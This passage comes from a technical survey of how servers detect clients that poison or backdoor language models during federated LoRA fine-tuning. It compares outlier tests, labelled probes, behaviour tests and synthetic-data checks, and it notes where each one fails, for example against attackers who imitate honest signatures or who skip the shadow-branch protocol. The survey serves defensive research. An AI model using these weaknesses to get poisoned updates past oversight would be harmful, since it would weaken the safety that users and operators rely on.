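If a parameter's median change is 0.02 and the median distance from that median is 0.01, a client whose parameter changed by 0.05 gets a $z$ of 3 for that parameter. The score $\delta_i$ is the median size of client $i$'s $z$ values, so a client stands out only if about half of its normalisation parameters changed unusually.

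The next step is to decide whether the current clients form one group or two. The server fits a normal distribution to their standardised signatures, then a mixture of two normal distributions, and compares the fits by the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(c) = -2\log L_c + p_c \log N$$

$L_c$ is the likelihood of the data with $c$ groups, $p_c$ is the number of fitted parameters and $N$ is the number of clients in the round. The server chooses the number of groups that gives the lower value, so it chooses two only if the second group improves the fit enough to offset the extra parameters. If it chooses one group, it keeps every client. Otherwise, it keeps the group with the lower median deviation score. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and a round without attackers need not produce any false alarms.

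The bank also reduces the problem of small samples. When a server samples three clients out of ten, two of the three may be malicious, but a bank covering all ten still has an honest majority. In the first ten rounds of screening, FedLNS produced better models when the bank already covered 75% of the clients than when screening started immediately, with perplexity 11% to 75% lower depending on the model.

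Li, Park and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, 20 of whom took part in each round. To make the clients differ, they cut a body of text into 400 consecutive pieces and gave each client two. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the perplexities, where lower is better, were:

| Model and text | Best other method, even mix | FedLNS, even mix | Best other method, uneven split | FedLNS, uneven split |
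|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | 1449.72 | 1281.63 | 1579.81 | 1286.50 |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | 725.76 | 697.62 | 731.73 | 658.21 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | 228.52 | 217.14 | 233.42 | 220.18 |

The uneven split made the best other method worse in all three cases, while FedLNS stayed almost the same or improved. On evenly mixed WikiText, FedLNS came close to the result of 1246.57 without attackers. These results suggest that differences in topic and style do not disturb the signatures much.

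However, the main results do not include a TPR or an FPR. A variant that always split the clients into two groups gave nearly the same perplexities as the one-or-two-group test. Either the test nearly always chose two groups under these attacks, or losing some honest clients made little difference to perplexity. The second possibility matters for clients with rare data, because excluding one would hardly change the average perplexity over all the text.

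The models and the attack also differ greatly from those in federated fine-tuning. Li, Park and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and their GPT-style model had a perplexity above 1,200 even with no defence and no attackers. The malicious clients replaced every target word with a random one, a crude attack that has little in common with teaching a model to answer harmful requests fluently. The threat model excludes attackers who imitate honest signatures, create extra identities or reset their existing ones.

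Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning freezes the normalisation layers along with the rest of the original model, so every client's FedLNS signature would be zero and the method could not tell clients apart. An operator could train those layers alongside the LoRA matrices, but would need a new trial to find out whether the signatures still separate malicious clients from honest ones.

### Separating shared structure from contamination

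LoRA updates may have a common structure even when they are far apart. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, propose a method called CLAIR that looks for this structure. They suppose that client $k$'s adapted weights have the form

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + B^{(k)}A$$

where honest clients have different matrices $B^{(k)}$ but nearly the same row space of $A$. The row space is the set of input directions to which the update can respond. Honest clients would thus pick up similar features of the input and use them differently.

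A small example shows why this helps. Suppose each update is a pair of numbers, and three honest clients send (−4, 0), (1, 0) and (6, 0), while a malicious client sends (1, 3). The honest update (1, 0) is 3 away from the malicious one and 5 away from each of the other honest ones, so a distance test would flag the wrong clients. But the honest updates differ from each other only in the first number, while the malicious update differs from all of them by 3 in the second.

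The server does not know the shared directions in advance. It takes the difference between every pair of clients' weights, which cancels the original model $W_0$, and stacks these differences into one large matrix $D$. It then splits $D$ into a shared part $L$ and a contaminated part $S$ by solving

$$\min_{L,S}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \omega_g\|D_g - L_g - S_g\|_F^2 + \lambda_L\|L\|_* + \lambda_S\sum_g\|S_g\|_F$$

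where $g$ runs over the pairs of clients and $\omega_g$ is a weight for each pair. The first term keeps $L + S$ close to the observed differences. The second favours an $L$ with few independent directions, and the third favours an $S$ that is zero for most pairs.

Finally, the server removes the shared directions from each pair's difference. A client passes a comparison if almost nothing remains, and the server keeps clients that pass at least half of their comparisons. With six honest clients among ten, an honest client should pass five of its nine comparisons, while a contaminated client should pass at most three. CLAIR then uses the accepted clients to refine a separate model for each of them, rather than one shared model.

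He and colleagues call a client contaminated if it is outlying, weakly related to the others or malicious. CLAIR therefore works as designed when it excludes an honest client whose task needs different input directions, but this is a false alarm when the goal is to detect malicious clients.

The recovery proofs require the honest clients to form a majority and to share a row space, at least approximately. Their $B$ matrices must vary enough to reveal that space, since identical honest updates would leave no differences to analyse. No single pair of clients may dominate the shared part. Every comparison between an honest and a contaminated client must also show some difference outside the shared directions, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that works entirely within them.

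The proofs also tolerate very little contamination. They require

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu r s}{G}} < \frac{ab}{(1+a)^2}$$

for some $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Here $r$ is the rank, $G$ is the number of pairs, $s$ is the number of pairs with at least one contaminated client, and $\mu \geq 1$ measures how unevenly the shared part is spread over the pairs. The right-hand side is always below 1/4, so $rs/G$ must be below 1/16 even in the best case. A single contaminated client among $K$ makes $s/G$ equal to $2/K$, which means that $K$ must exceed $32r$. At rank 3, that is more than 96 clients, and at rank 32, a common choice for language models, more than 1,024.

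CLAIR can work outside these limits. He and colleagues simulated linear models at rank 2 with 40% of the clients contaminated. CLAIR found at least 99% of the contaminated clients when the weight matrices were 10×10 or 20×20, and 75% to 80% when they were 50×50. In the 50×50 case, the reported accuracies imply that it excluded no honest clients. The lower detection rate at the largest size is a concern because the weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model have thousands of rows.

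They also ran a test with nine honest clients and one contaminated client. The model was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but with only two attention blocks. Its task was to continue a string of letters that had appeared earlier in the input. In one version, all the honest clients had the same task, and in the other they differed in letter frequencies and in the length of the repeated string. The contaminated client trained on a mismatched copying task. CLAIR identified it in both versions, though when the honest clients differed, the results for the eight individual weight matrices were less consistent. The average accuracies for the honest clients were:

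| Honest clients | Local training only | FedAvg, all clients | FedAvg, honest clients only | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task settings | 78.27% | 62.94% | 79.17% | 78.48% |
| Different task settings | 77.77% | 75.96% | 76.96% | 77.90% |

When the honest clients differed, averaging only their models gave worse results than training each client alone. CLAIR avoided this loss but beat local training by only 0.13 points.

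A server operator would also have to choose the threshold for "almost nothing". He et al. set it to 0.5 in the first version and 0.01 in the second. They knew which version they were running, but an operator may not know how much the honest clients differ.

CLAIR's assumption of one shared row space is less plausible for a federation with several types of task. The earlier example had six medical clients, six maths clients and three malicious ones. If the two honest groups respond to different input directions and the server recovers only the medical directions, each medical client agrees with five of the other 14 clients. This is less than half, so the server would exclude everyone. A larger shared space that covers both subjects might avoid this, but He and colleagues leave federations with several collaborating groups to future work.

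### Rescuing honest clients after clustering

Clustering will flag some honest clients by mistake, and FedSurrogate tries to correct this afterwards. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between the clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the highest averages relative to the median layer and runs HDBSCAN on only those layers. The largest cluster becomes the trusted group and the other clients become suspects. Abacha and colleagues expect a backdoor to cause disagreement in a few layers, which a comparison of whole updates would dilute. But honest clients with different tasks could also cause the greatest disagreement, and the server would then select the layers where honest clients differ most.

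The second stage checks both groups again. Using a fixed set of middle and late layers, the server scores how closely each client's difference from the average model aligns with the average update. It averages these scores over rounds, so one unusual round is not enough to flag a client. It then moves trusted clients with extreme scores to the suspect group and returns some suspects to the trusted group. The paper's description of this step is inconsistent, because it describes honest clients as scoring high but gives a rule that returns suspects with low scores.

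For each client that remains a suspect, the server replaces the selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the other layers. This modified update gets a weight of 0.3, while a rescued client's update gets 0.7 and a trusted client's gets 1. If 14 of 20 clients were trusted, two were rescued and four remained suspects, each suspect would have 1.8% of the total weight, compared with 5% in a plain average. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore still contributes a little, but it loses the layers in which it may have been most distinctive.

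Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate only on image classifiers. They used four datasets, 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet α of 0.5 over the image classes. Across three types of backdoor, FedSurrogate had a TPR of 98.8% to 100% and an FPR of 1.1% to 9.1%. FLAME also detected nearly all the malicious clients, but it excluded about 32% of the honest ones.

The false alarms probably lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, average accuracy was 69.75% under FedAvg, 66.68% under FedSurrogate and 56.75% under FLAME. FLAME also adds noise to the model, so exclusions do not explain the whole difference. But FedSurrogate's rescue stage raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.56 points, more than any of its other stages.

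FedSurrogate also kept the ASR below 2.6% on both photograph datasets when attackers knew how it worked. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 1.6% until 35% of the clients were malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and to 75% at 45%.

These results are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on language models. FLAME had a TPR of almost 100% in these image trials but only 16% in Chen and colleagues' trials on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so a detector that succeeds on images can fail when the model and task change. Safety poisoning also resembles honest training more than an image backdoor does, and it may not be concentrated in five layers.

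To work with LoRA, the method would also have to copy a layer's $A$ and $B$ matrices together, because one client's $B$ multiplied by another's $A$ may not resemble either client's update. A malicious client's remaining layers would still be included in the average, and only a trial could show whether they contain enough poison to weaken the model's refusals.

### What honest clients still need to have in common

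All four detectors still rely on a common feature among honest clients:

| Detector | What most honest clients must share | Honest clients at risk of exclusion | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | A similar position in the network of clients | Those in a group of unusual size | Chat and language models with about 7 billion parameters |
| FedLNS | Similar changes to the normalisation layers | Those whose text shifts these layers differently | Small language models trained from scratch |
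| CLAIR | The same input directions in their updates | Those whose task needs other directions | Linear models and a two-block Transformer |
| FedSurrogate | Similar updates in the selected layers, or an acceptable score over many rounds | Those that stay unusual in every round | Image classifiers |

FedGraph's assumption is the most tolerant of honest clients who all differ from one another, because they can still be alike in having no close neighbours. It is less suited to a federation with a few large groups. CLAIR tolerates large differences in how clients use the shared input directions but not in the directions themselves. FedLNS and FedSurrogate assume that honest clients are similar only in part of the model.

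None of the four papers tests detection of safety poisoning when honest clients have different types of task. Li and colleagues' earlier federation of medical and maths clients would be a good test, because ClippedClustering worked on each subject alone and failed on the two together. A high TPR and a low FPR there would be much stronger evidence than the same rates on another Dirichlet split of a single dataset.

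All four detectors identify the malicious group by its size or by its distance from the majority. Three malicious clients with a common goal may agree with one another, change the normalisation layers in an unusual way and stay unusual in every round, but so may three honest clients if they are the only ones working in Telugu. The server can therefore tell from the comparison that a small group differs from the rest, but not whether that group is harmful.

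## Experiments: detectors trained on labelled attacks

A server that already has examples of malicious updates can learn which differences between clients indicate an attack. Safe-FedLLM, by Tao and colleagues, uses this approach. Before the federation starts, the operator fine-tunes the model on known harmless and harmful data, labels the resulting updates, and uses them to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates how likely an update is to be malicious. The probe then scores each client separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. FedGraph, by Chen and colleagues, instead compares clients with one another.

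### How the probe scores an update

The probe uses only the LoRA $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. After local step $t$, it takes the change since the start of the round, $B_t - B_0$, for each of these matrices and joins the changes into one long list of numbers, $x$. It then computes

$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c), \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

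The labelled examples determine the constant $c$ and the vector $a$, which has one weight for each entry of $x$. Both stay fixed during federated training. The function σ (here not a standard deviation) turns the result into a probability, and an update counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8. Because $x$ is divided by its length, only the direction of the update matters. On Llama3.1-8B, the 3.41 million trainable parameters that Tao and colleagues report would be consistent with LoRA pairs on two matrices per layer, and $x$ would then have 40,960 entries.

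Safe-FedLLM has three versions, which differ in how they turn the probe's scores into client weights. The step version scores the update after each of the ten local steps and keeps a running count of harmless and malicious verdicts for each client, in which older verdicts gradually count for less. The client's weight is the share of harmless verdicts in this count. The client version scores only the final update of the round, converts the score to a weight, and averages this weight over all the rounds the client has joined.

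In the shadow version, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices that serves only for detection and never enters the shared model. If the probe flags a share ρ of the steps in this shadow branch, the client's weight is

$$w = (1-\rho)^7$$

One flagged step out of ten lowers the weight to 0.48, and five lower it to 0.008.

The server multiplies each client's usual FedAvg weight by $w$. If the average $w$ in a round is below 0.2, it skips the round and keeps the old model. This helps with the small samples on which the outlier tests failed. If a sample contains two malicious clients with $w = 0$ and one honest client with $w = 1$, the server uses only the honest update, and if all three are malicious, it skips the round. The client version is more lenient, because a client with a score of 1 still gets a weight of 0.13 for that round. Two such clients sampled with one honest client would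 have 21% of the total weight.

### Detection and safety in chat federations

Tao and colleagues tested the probe in the same federations as the outlier tests, again with three malicious clients among ten. When the malicious clients held BeaverTails data, the MD-Judge scores were:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
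| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Best defence without a probe | 20.58 | 7.69 | 67.12 | 64.62 |
| Step version | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Client version | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Shadow version | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

The shadow version restored nearly all the safety lost to the attack in all four cases. The other two versions did about as well on Llama3.1-8B, except for the client version with LMSYS-Chat. They were much weaker on Qwen2.5-7B, where both scored below DnC with LMSYS-Chat.

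For the first case in the table, Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat, the detection rates were:

| Version | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 98.0% | 4.75% |
| Client | 100% | 7.5% |
| Shadow | 100% | 0% |

The client version's rates are consistent with a test on 20 malicious updates, all of which were flagged, and 40 honest updates, three of which were flagged. With three clients per round, these 60 updates would take 20 rounds. The same clients send updates repeatedly, as in FedGraph's trial, so the 60 updates are not independent tests.

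In trials with other datasets and with 20% to 50% of clients malicious, the false positive rate ranged from 2.5% to 18% for the step and client versions but never exceeded 0.6% for the shadow version. The method also worked without an honest majority, when half the clients were malicious. In that setting, the shadow version scored 75.38 on LMSYS-Chat, compared with 7.69 for FedAvg. On WildChat it scored 41.54, compared with 5.00 for FedAvg, but this was 12 points below the score without an attack.

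### Why updates can be both "indistinguishable" and separable

Ye and colleagues argue that a server can hardly tell malicious updates from honest ones by their parameters, and their similarity map showed no clusters. But Tao and colleagues found that a simple linear formula separates the two. Both can be right if the safety-related difference between malicious and honest updates is small compared with the other differences among updates.

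Suppose each update is a pair of numbers. The first depends mostly on the topic of the client's data and varies a lot. The second depends on whether the client teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. Four honest and two malicious clients send the updates below, and a probe has learned from labelled examples to use $a = (0, 10)$ and $c = -6$. (The example skips the division by length, which would not change which clients stand out on the second number.)

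| Client | Update | Distance from the mean | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (−6, 0.2) | 6.00 | 0.02 |
| honest | (−2, −0.2) | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| honest | (2, −0.2) | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| honest | (6, 0.2) | 6.00 | 0.02 |
| malicious | (−3, 1) | 3.07 | 0.98 |
| malicious | (3, 1) | 3.07 | 0.98 |

Excluding the two clients farthest from the mean removes two honest clients and no malicious ones, for a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 50%. A spectral test would do no better, since the second number in each update accounts for only 1.5% of the total variance. Cosine similarity is also misleading, because the two malicious updates have a similarity of −0.8 to each other, while the malicious update at (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.96 to the honest update at (6, 0.2). The probe uses only the second number and classifies every client correctly.

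The probe learns from the labels to use the second number. Without them, the server would have to pick the right direction out of tens of thousands. Searching for one that splits the clients neatly would not be enough, because with only ten clients and 40,960 numbers for each, some direction can almost always separate any two groups of them. Such a direction is meaningful only if it also separates new updates.

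The plot that Tao and colleagues use to show that honest and malicious updates are separable is weak evidence. They made it partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to choose the axes that best separate the groups, so some gap is expected. The detection rates during federated training are better evidence because the probe had not trained on those updates.

Another difference is that Ye and colleagues compared updates from the last round of a mixed federation, whereas Tao and colleagues scored first-layer changes and trained the probe on early rounds. Running the probe on Ye and colleagues' federation would give a more direct comparison.

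### Familiar attacks and familiar clients

The probe's training examples resemble the updates it later classifies because they come from the same chat collections and the same two sources of harmful answers as the federation's data. Tao and colleagues excluded samples that overlap with the test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising individual conversations. But it could still learn to recognise the style of a dataset. BeaverTails also contains answers that people labelled safe, which would make a useful control. If the probe flagged an honest client that trained on those answers, it would be responding to the dataset's style rather than to harmful content.

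The honest clients in the tests also resemble those in the training examples. In each main trial, they all hold chats from a single collection, so the FPR is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag an honest client that trains on medical questions or code. In the example above, an honest hospital whose unusual data produced the update (0, 1) would score 0.98, the same as the attackers. A new kind of attack that produced (3, 0) would score 0.002. The labels help with heterogeneity only if the learned direction also works for clients and attacks that the examples do not cover.

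Outside federated learning, labelled detectors have worked on more varied honest data. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports accuracies of 98% to 100% for a classifier trained on labelled backdoored adapters (adapters are the finished sets of LoRA matrices that people share online). *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a logistic classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three models. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including general instructions, maths, code and question answering. The classifier used only 20 numbers per adapter, such as the size of the update in one weight matrix and how strongly that update concentrates in a single direction. It made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per model.

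However, the clean adapters in the test came from four of the eight training datasets, and the backdoored ones used the same two triggers as in training. The classifier can evidently handle several honest task types when it has seen examples of each, but it was not tested on an unfamiliar one. A finished adapter also reflects much more training than the ten local steps in a federated update, so its statistics should be less noisy.

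Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that later layers separated the two groups much better than early ones. On a combined measure of separability from 0 to 1, layer 3 scored 0.27, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. Safe-FedLLM uses only the first layer. Safety poisoning may leave traces in different layers than backdoors do, but a federated probe that also used later layers would be worth testing.

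### Matching seeds and models

The probe works only if clients start from the same random LoRA values, or seed, that the operator used when training it. This follows from how LoRA learns. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, then the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^\top$$

$A$ starts with random values, so two clients with the same data but different seeds change $B$ differently. For example, if $G = (1, 2)$, starting from $A = (1, 0)$ gives a gradient of 1, while starting from $A = (0, -1)$ gives −2. A probe trained to treat one sign as malicious would classify these two clients differently, although their data are the same.

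In the standard scheme, the server sends every client the same starting values, so it can also use those values to train the probe. But Tao and colleagues warn that a matching seed may be hard to guarantee in practice. An operator also cannot reuse a probe from one federation in another that started from a different seed.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives independent evidence that the seed can matter more than the poison. The paper measures how much the size of the update in a finished adapter varies across the model's weight matrices. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this number was higher in each of 30 poisoned adapters than in any of four clean ones. With 7 billion parameters, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 64% of the time. Changing the amount of poison with the seed fixed shifted the number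 by at most 0.0000027, while changing the seed alone shifted it by up to 0.0000064. A probe uses many more numbers, so it may do better, but the same variation affects it.

Changing the model causes a similar problem. Tao and colleagues expect a probe trained for one model to work poorly on another, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each of their three models. An operator who upgrades the base model would therefore have to create and label new malicious updates.

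### Drift over rounds and the shadow branch

The probe also becomes less reliable as training goes on. It learned from updates in the first ten rounds, but later updates look different because the shared model keeps changing and the learning rate falls. Tao and colleagues found that, for the step and client versions, the share of flagged updates that were actually malicious fell steadily. They therefore stop updating the weights after round 20 and keep them fixed for the remaining 80 rounds.

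This works only if most clients have taken part before the weights freeze. With ten clients and three sampled at random per round, the chance that a given client has not taken part in the first 20 rounds is $0.7^{20}$, or less than 0.1%. With 100 clients and the same sample size, it is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, so more than half the clients would have no score. Frozen weights also cannot adjust if a client's data change later.

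The shadow version avoids most of the drift because the shadow branch is separate from the shared model and has a constant learning rate. This probably explains its near-perfect detection rates. But the client trains the shadow branch itself, and the server cannot see the data, so it cannot directly check that the shadow branch and the main update reflect the same data. The reported rates therefore depend on malicious clients following this part of the protocol. The step version has a similar weakness because it needs intermediate results that only the client can supply. Only the client version relies entirely on the update that enters the average, and it had the lowest MD-Judge scores in both LMSYS-Chat trials in the table.

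The shadow branch also doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which is a burden for clients with limited hardware. Because it ran in parallel, total training time rose only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

### Retraining the detector as tasks change

One way to deal with change is to keep training the detector. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, do this in a federation that learns a series of tasks one after another. For each new task, the operator collects new labelled updates and trains the detector on them. Training on new examples can make a classifier forget older ones, so Safe-FCL restricts how the detector's weights may change. If $V$ is one layer of the detector and $D$ is the change that ordinary training would make, the new weights are

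$$V_{\text{new}} = V + D - (DU)U^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are the input directions that mattered most for earlier tasks, and the formula protects them by removing the part of $D$ that lies along them. For example, if $D = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $U$ protects the first input, the detector changes only by $(0, 0.4)$. It gives the same output as before for inputs along the protected direction and can still learn from other inputs.

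Safe-FCL also weights parts of an update separately. Each client $i$ first gets a weight $w_i$ from the detector, by the same formula as in the shadow version. For each LoRA module $m$, the server then measures how far the client's change departs in size and direction from past changes to that module. It multiplies the module's contribution by

$$g_{i,m} = e^{-\lambda(1-w_i)\,d_{i,m}}$$

where $d_{i,m}$ is this departure and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If $w_i = 1$, then $g_{i,m} = 1$ however unusual the module is. With λ = 1, a client with $w_i = 0.5$ and a departure of 2 keeps only 37% of its contribution to that module. This is a sensible way to treat clients with rare data, because being unusual costs them nothing unless the detector also suspects them. If the detector does flag them wrongly, they lose influence twice.

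Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with three malicious clients among ten. The four tasks were question answering about physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security, in that order, with 100 rounds for each. After each task, they measured the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely, using the phrase check and averaging over all tasks so far:

| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
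|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.62 | 59.67 | 45.53 | 53.79 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step version | 84.38 | 89.98 | 56.18 | 90.79 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | 53.38 | 90.56 | 80.50 | 92.13 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.44 | 93.24 | 85.47 | 92.54 |

The step version lost 34 points during task 3 and regained them during task 4. Scores on earlier tasks also fell, with physical safety dropping from 92.07 to 47.55 before returning to 92.54. An operator who tested this defence after task 2 and released the model after task 3 would have released a much less safe model than expected.

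The new task's effect on the detector is probably not the only cause of the collapse. FedAvg, which has no detector, also lost 14 points during task 3, so this stage of training seems to have lowered scores by itself. When Ma and colleagues reordered the tasks, putting digital security first and physical safety last, deception still came third, but the step version scored 88.81 after it. The collapse therefore depended on the sequence of tasks or on chance variation between runs.

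Detector accuracy was also a poor guide to the model's safety. In the original task order, the detection accuracy of Safe-FedLLM's client version rose from 86.67% after the second task to 91.11% after the third, but the average safety score fell from 72.03 to 50.27. Accuracy does not distinguish missed attackers from false alarms, and the client version gives some weight even to clients it scores as certainly malicious.

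By the end of the task sequence, Safe-FCL beat the shadow version by only 0.41 points on the phrase check and 0.64 points on MD-Judge. The scores fit a test with 429 harmful requests per task, so these gains correspond to about 7 and 11 answers out of 1,716. In the other task order, the final gains were larger, at 2.38 and 1.04 points. The benefit was clearest earlier in the sequence. After task 3, for example, Safe-FCL led by 5 points on the phrase check. The final phrase-check score was slightly higher (92.78) without separate weighting of modules.

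### The unseen domain

Ma and colleagues then froze the detector and moved the federation to a fifth domain, discrimination and interpersonal harm. The detector classified 96.60% of updates correctly, compared with 91.67% for the best version of Safe-FedLLM. In the other task order, the figures were 95.87% and 94.40%. The protected directions raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points in the first order but by 5.9 in the second, so their value for new domains is uncertain.

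This is better evidence of transfer than the original Safe-FedLLM trials. The honest data also include safe answers to harmful requests, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising dangerous topics. But only the subject of the requests was new. Ma and colleagues built all five domains from the same pool of 34 data sources, and the malicious clients always trained on harmful answers to harmful requests. As in FedGraph's trial on harmful requests, the honest clients' refusals may also have made the two groups easier to separate. Ma and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector or coordinate with one another, which they leave to future work.

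### Testing unfamiliar honest tasks and attacks

A stronger test would keep whole types of honest task and attack out of the probe's training data. The operator could train the probe on chat data and BeaverTails, freeze its weights and threshold, then run it in the earlier federation of medical and maths clients. Other honest clients could hold code or texts in languages missing from the probe's training data. The malicious clients could use a new source of harmful answers in some runs and a backdoor in others.

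The test should report the FPR for each honest task separately. If a federation has 95 chat clients and five that write in Telugu, a detector that flags all five and nobody else has an FPR of only 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's FPR is below 5% requires at least 59 independent honest clients from that group with no false alarms, and these trials had only about seven honest clients. Repeating the runs with new seeds, and retraining the probe each time, would show whether the result depends on a lucky seed.

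High detection rates on both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar attacks would suggest that the probe has learned something general about harmful training. If the FPR rose but the TPR stayed high, the operator could add honest examples of the missing tasks. A low TPR on new attacks would be harder to fix, because the operator can label only attacks that someone has thought of.

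## Evidence from outside the updates: data checks, behaviour tests and repair

A server can check directly for the harm an attack would cause, without having foreseen the attack. It can add one client's update to the shared model, give the resulting model a list of harmful requests, and compare its refusals with those of the model it sent out. This behaviour test needs neither labelled attacks nor an honest majority. It uses information that the server cannot get by comparing updates, so the lower bounds for such comparisons do not apply. An honest hospital with an unusual update would pass if the resulting model still refused harmful requests.

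### Testing what an update does

Testing each client's update separately measures its full effect. When the server averages updates from ten clients with equal amounts of data, a single malicious update has only a tenth of the weight, so the shared model may keep refusing harmful requests until the damage has built up over several rounds.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The safety scores reported by Ye and colleagues are consistent with a test of 520 harmful requests. Testing three clients per round on all 520 for 100 rounds would produce 156,000 answers, and a second model would have to judge each one. Using 50 requests per client reduces the total to 15,000 but makes the results less precise. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests overall, its compliance rate on a random 50 will usually be between 2% and 18%. A malicious client whose few local training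 steps raised compliance by five percentage points would therefore be hard to spot in one round.

Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran safety tests only on combined models, so their results are indirect evidence about single clients. Li and colleagues' results do suggest something else worth testing. When all the honest clients worked on one subject, they also measured accuracy on the other:

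| Honest clients' subject | Aggregation | ASR on AdvBench | Change in accuracy on the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Plain averaging | 83.5% | −8.9 points |
| Medicine | DnC | 1.0% | −0.6 |
| Medicine | ClippedClustering | 0.0% | −0.5 |
| Maths | Plain averaging | 49.5% | −30.7 |
| Maths | DnC | 85.5% | −14.5 |
| Maths | ClippedClustering | 3.0% | −3.9 |

The median and the geometric median fit the same pattern. Accuracy on the other subject fell by at least 5 points whenever the attack succeeded and by less than 4 whenever it failed. A server might therefore detect safety poisoning by testing the model on a subject that no client trains on. But the attack failed in only three cases, and ClippedClustering also limits how much honest clients can change the model.

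The choice of prompts matters a lot. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in a federation where 40% of the data was harmful. The model complied with the following shares of harmful requests:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (direct requests) | 10.8% | 30.8% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 24.0% | 44.0% |
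| TAP (prompts that a program keeps rewriting) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| DAN (role-play prompts) | 83.56% | 78.51% |

On the role-play prompts, the poisoned model did slightly better than the original, so a server that used only this test would have missed the problem.

The starting model matters too. The version of Qwen without safety training complied with 62.8% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning and 58.7% afterwards, so the poisoned model looks slightly safer than its starting point. Ye and colleagues' federation also started from a model without safety training, so the server there would have to estimate how safe the model would have become with honest clients only.

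Such an estimate is difficult because honest data can also weaken refusals. With no attacker, Ye and colleagues' model scored 23 points lower on MD-Judge when the honest clients held WildChat data instead of LMSYS-Chat data. If single clients' models differ as much, a server that sets its threshold using LMSYS-Chat could flag most honest WildChat clients. An operator could fine-tune the model on harmless data from each task to measure how much its refusals normally weaken, but only for tasks it has data for, so it would have no baseline for a hospital's private records.

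Backdoors are even harder to find, because the server has to guess the trigger. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used triggers such as odd words, a whole sentence, words in two separate parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the model gave the planted answer to more than 90% of triggered questions in 13 of 16 settings. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within 5 points of that of a model trained on clean data.

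### Judging clients on synthetic data

A server can also judge clients by how well their models do on ordinary examples. In FLTrust, an earlier method, the server trains a reference model on a small clean dataset that resembles the clients' data, and accepts clients whose models point in a similar direction. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider such a dataset unrealistic because the server does not know what the clients' data look like. Their method, SafeFL, instead builds a dataset from the history of the shared model.

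The server saves the shared models from the first 25 or 30 rounds. It picks two of them that are 15 rounds apart, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+15}$, and trains the earlier one for 15 steps on synthetic examples $X$ with labels $Y$. If $\hat\theta$ is the result, the server adjusts the examples and labels to solve

$$\min_{X,Y}\ \|\hat\theta - \theta_{t+15}\|^2$$

It repeats this with different pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 times in all. The 100 finished examples need not look like anyone's data, but training on them should change the model in roughly the same way as the clients' data did.

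In each later round, the server measures every client's loss on these examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median. The other version groups the losses into clusters and keeps the clients in the largest one. If seven honest clients have losses around 1 and three malicious ones have losses around 3, the clustering version keeps all seven honest clients, while the median version keeps only five of them.

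Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets, with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. The reported accuracies match the reported false positives and false negatives only if those two columns are swapped. With the columns swapped, SafeFL's clustering version had a TPR of 90% to 100% and an FPR of at most 9% across six attacks. FLAME's FPR was 8% to 33%.

The median version's results are harder to accept. The rule Dou and colleagues describe flags about half the clients in every round, so when nobody is malicious it should classify only about half of them correctly, but they report 92% to 99%.

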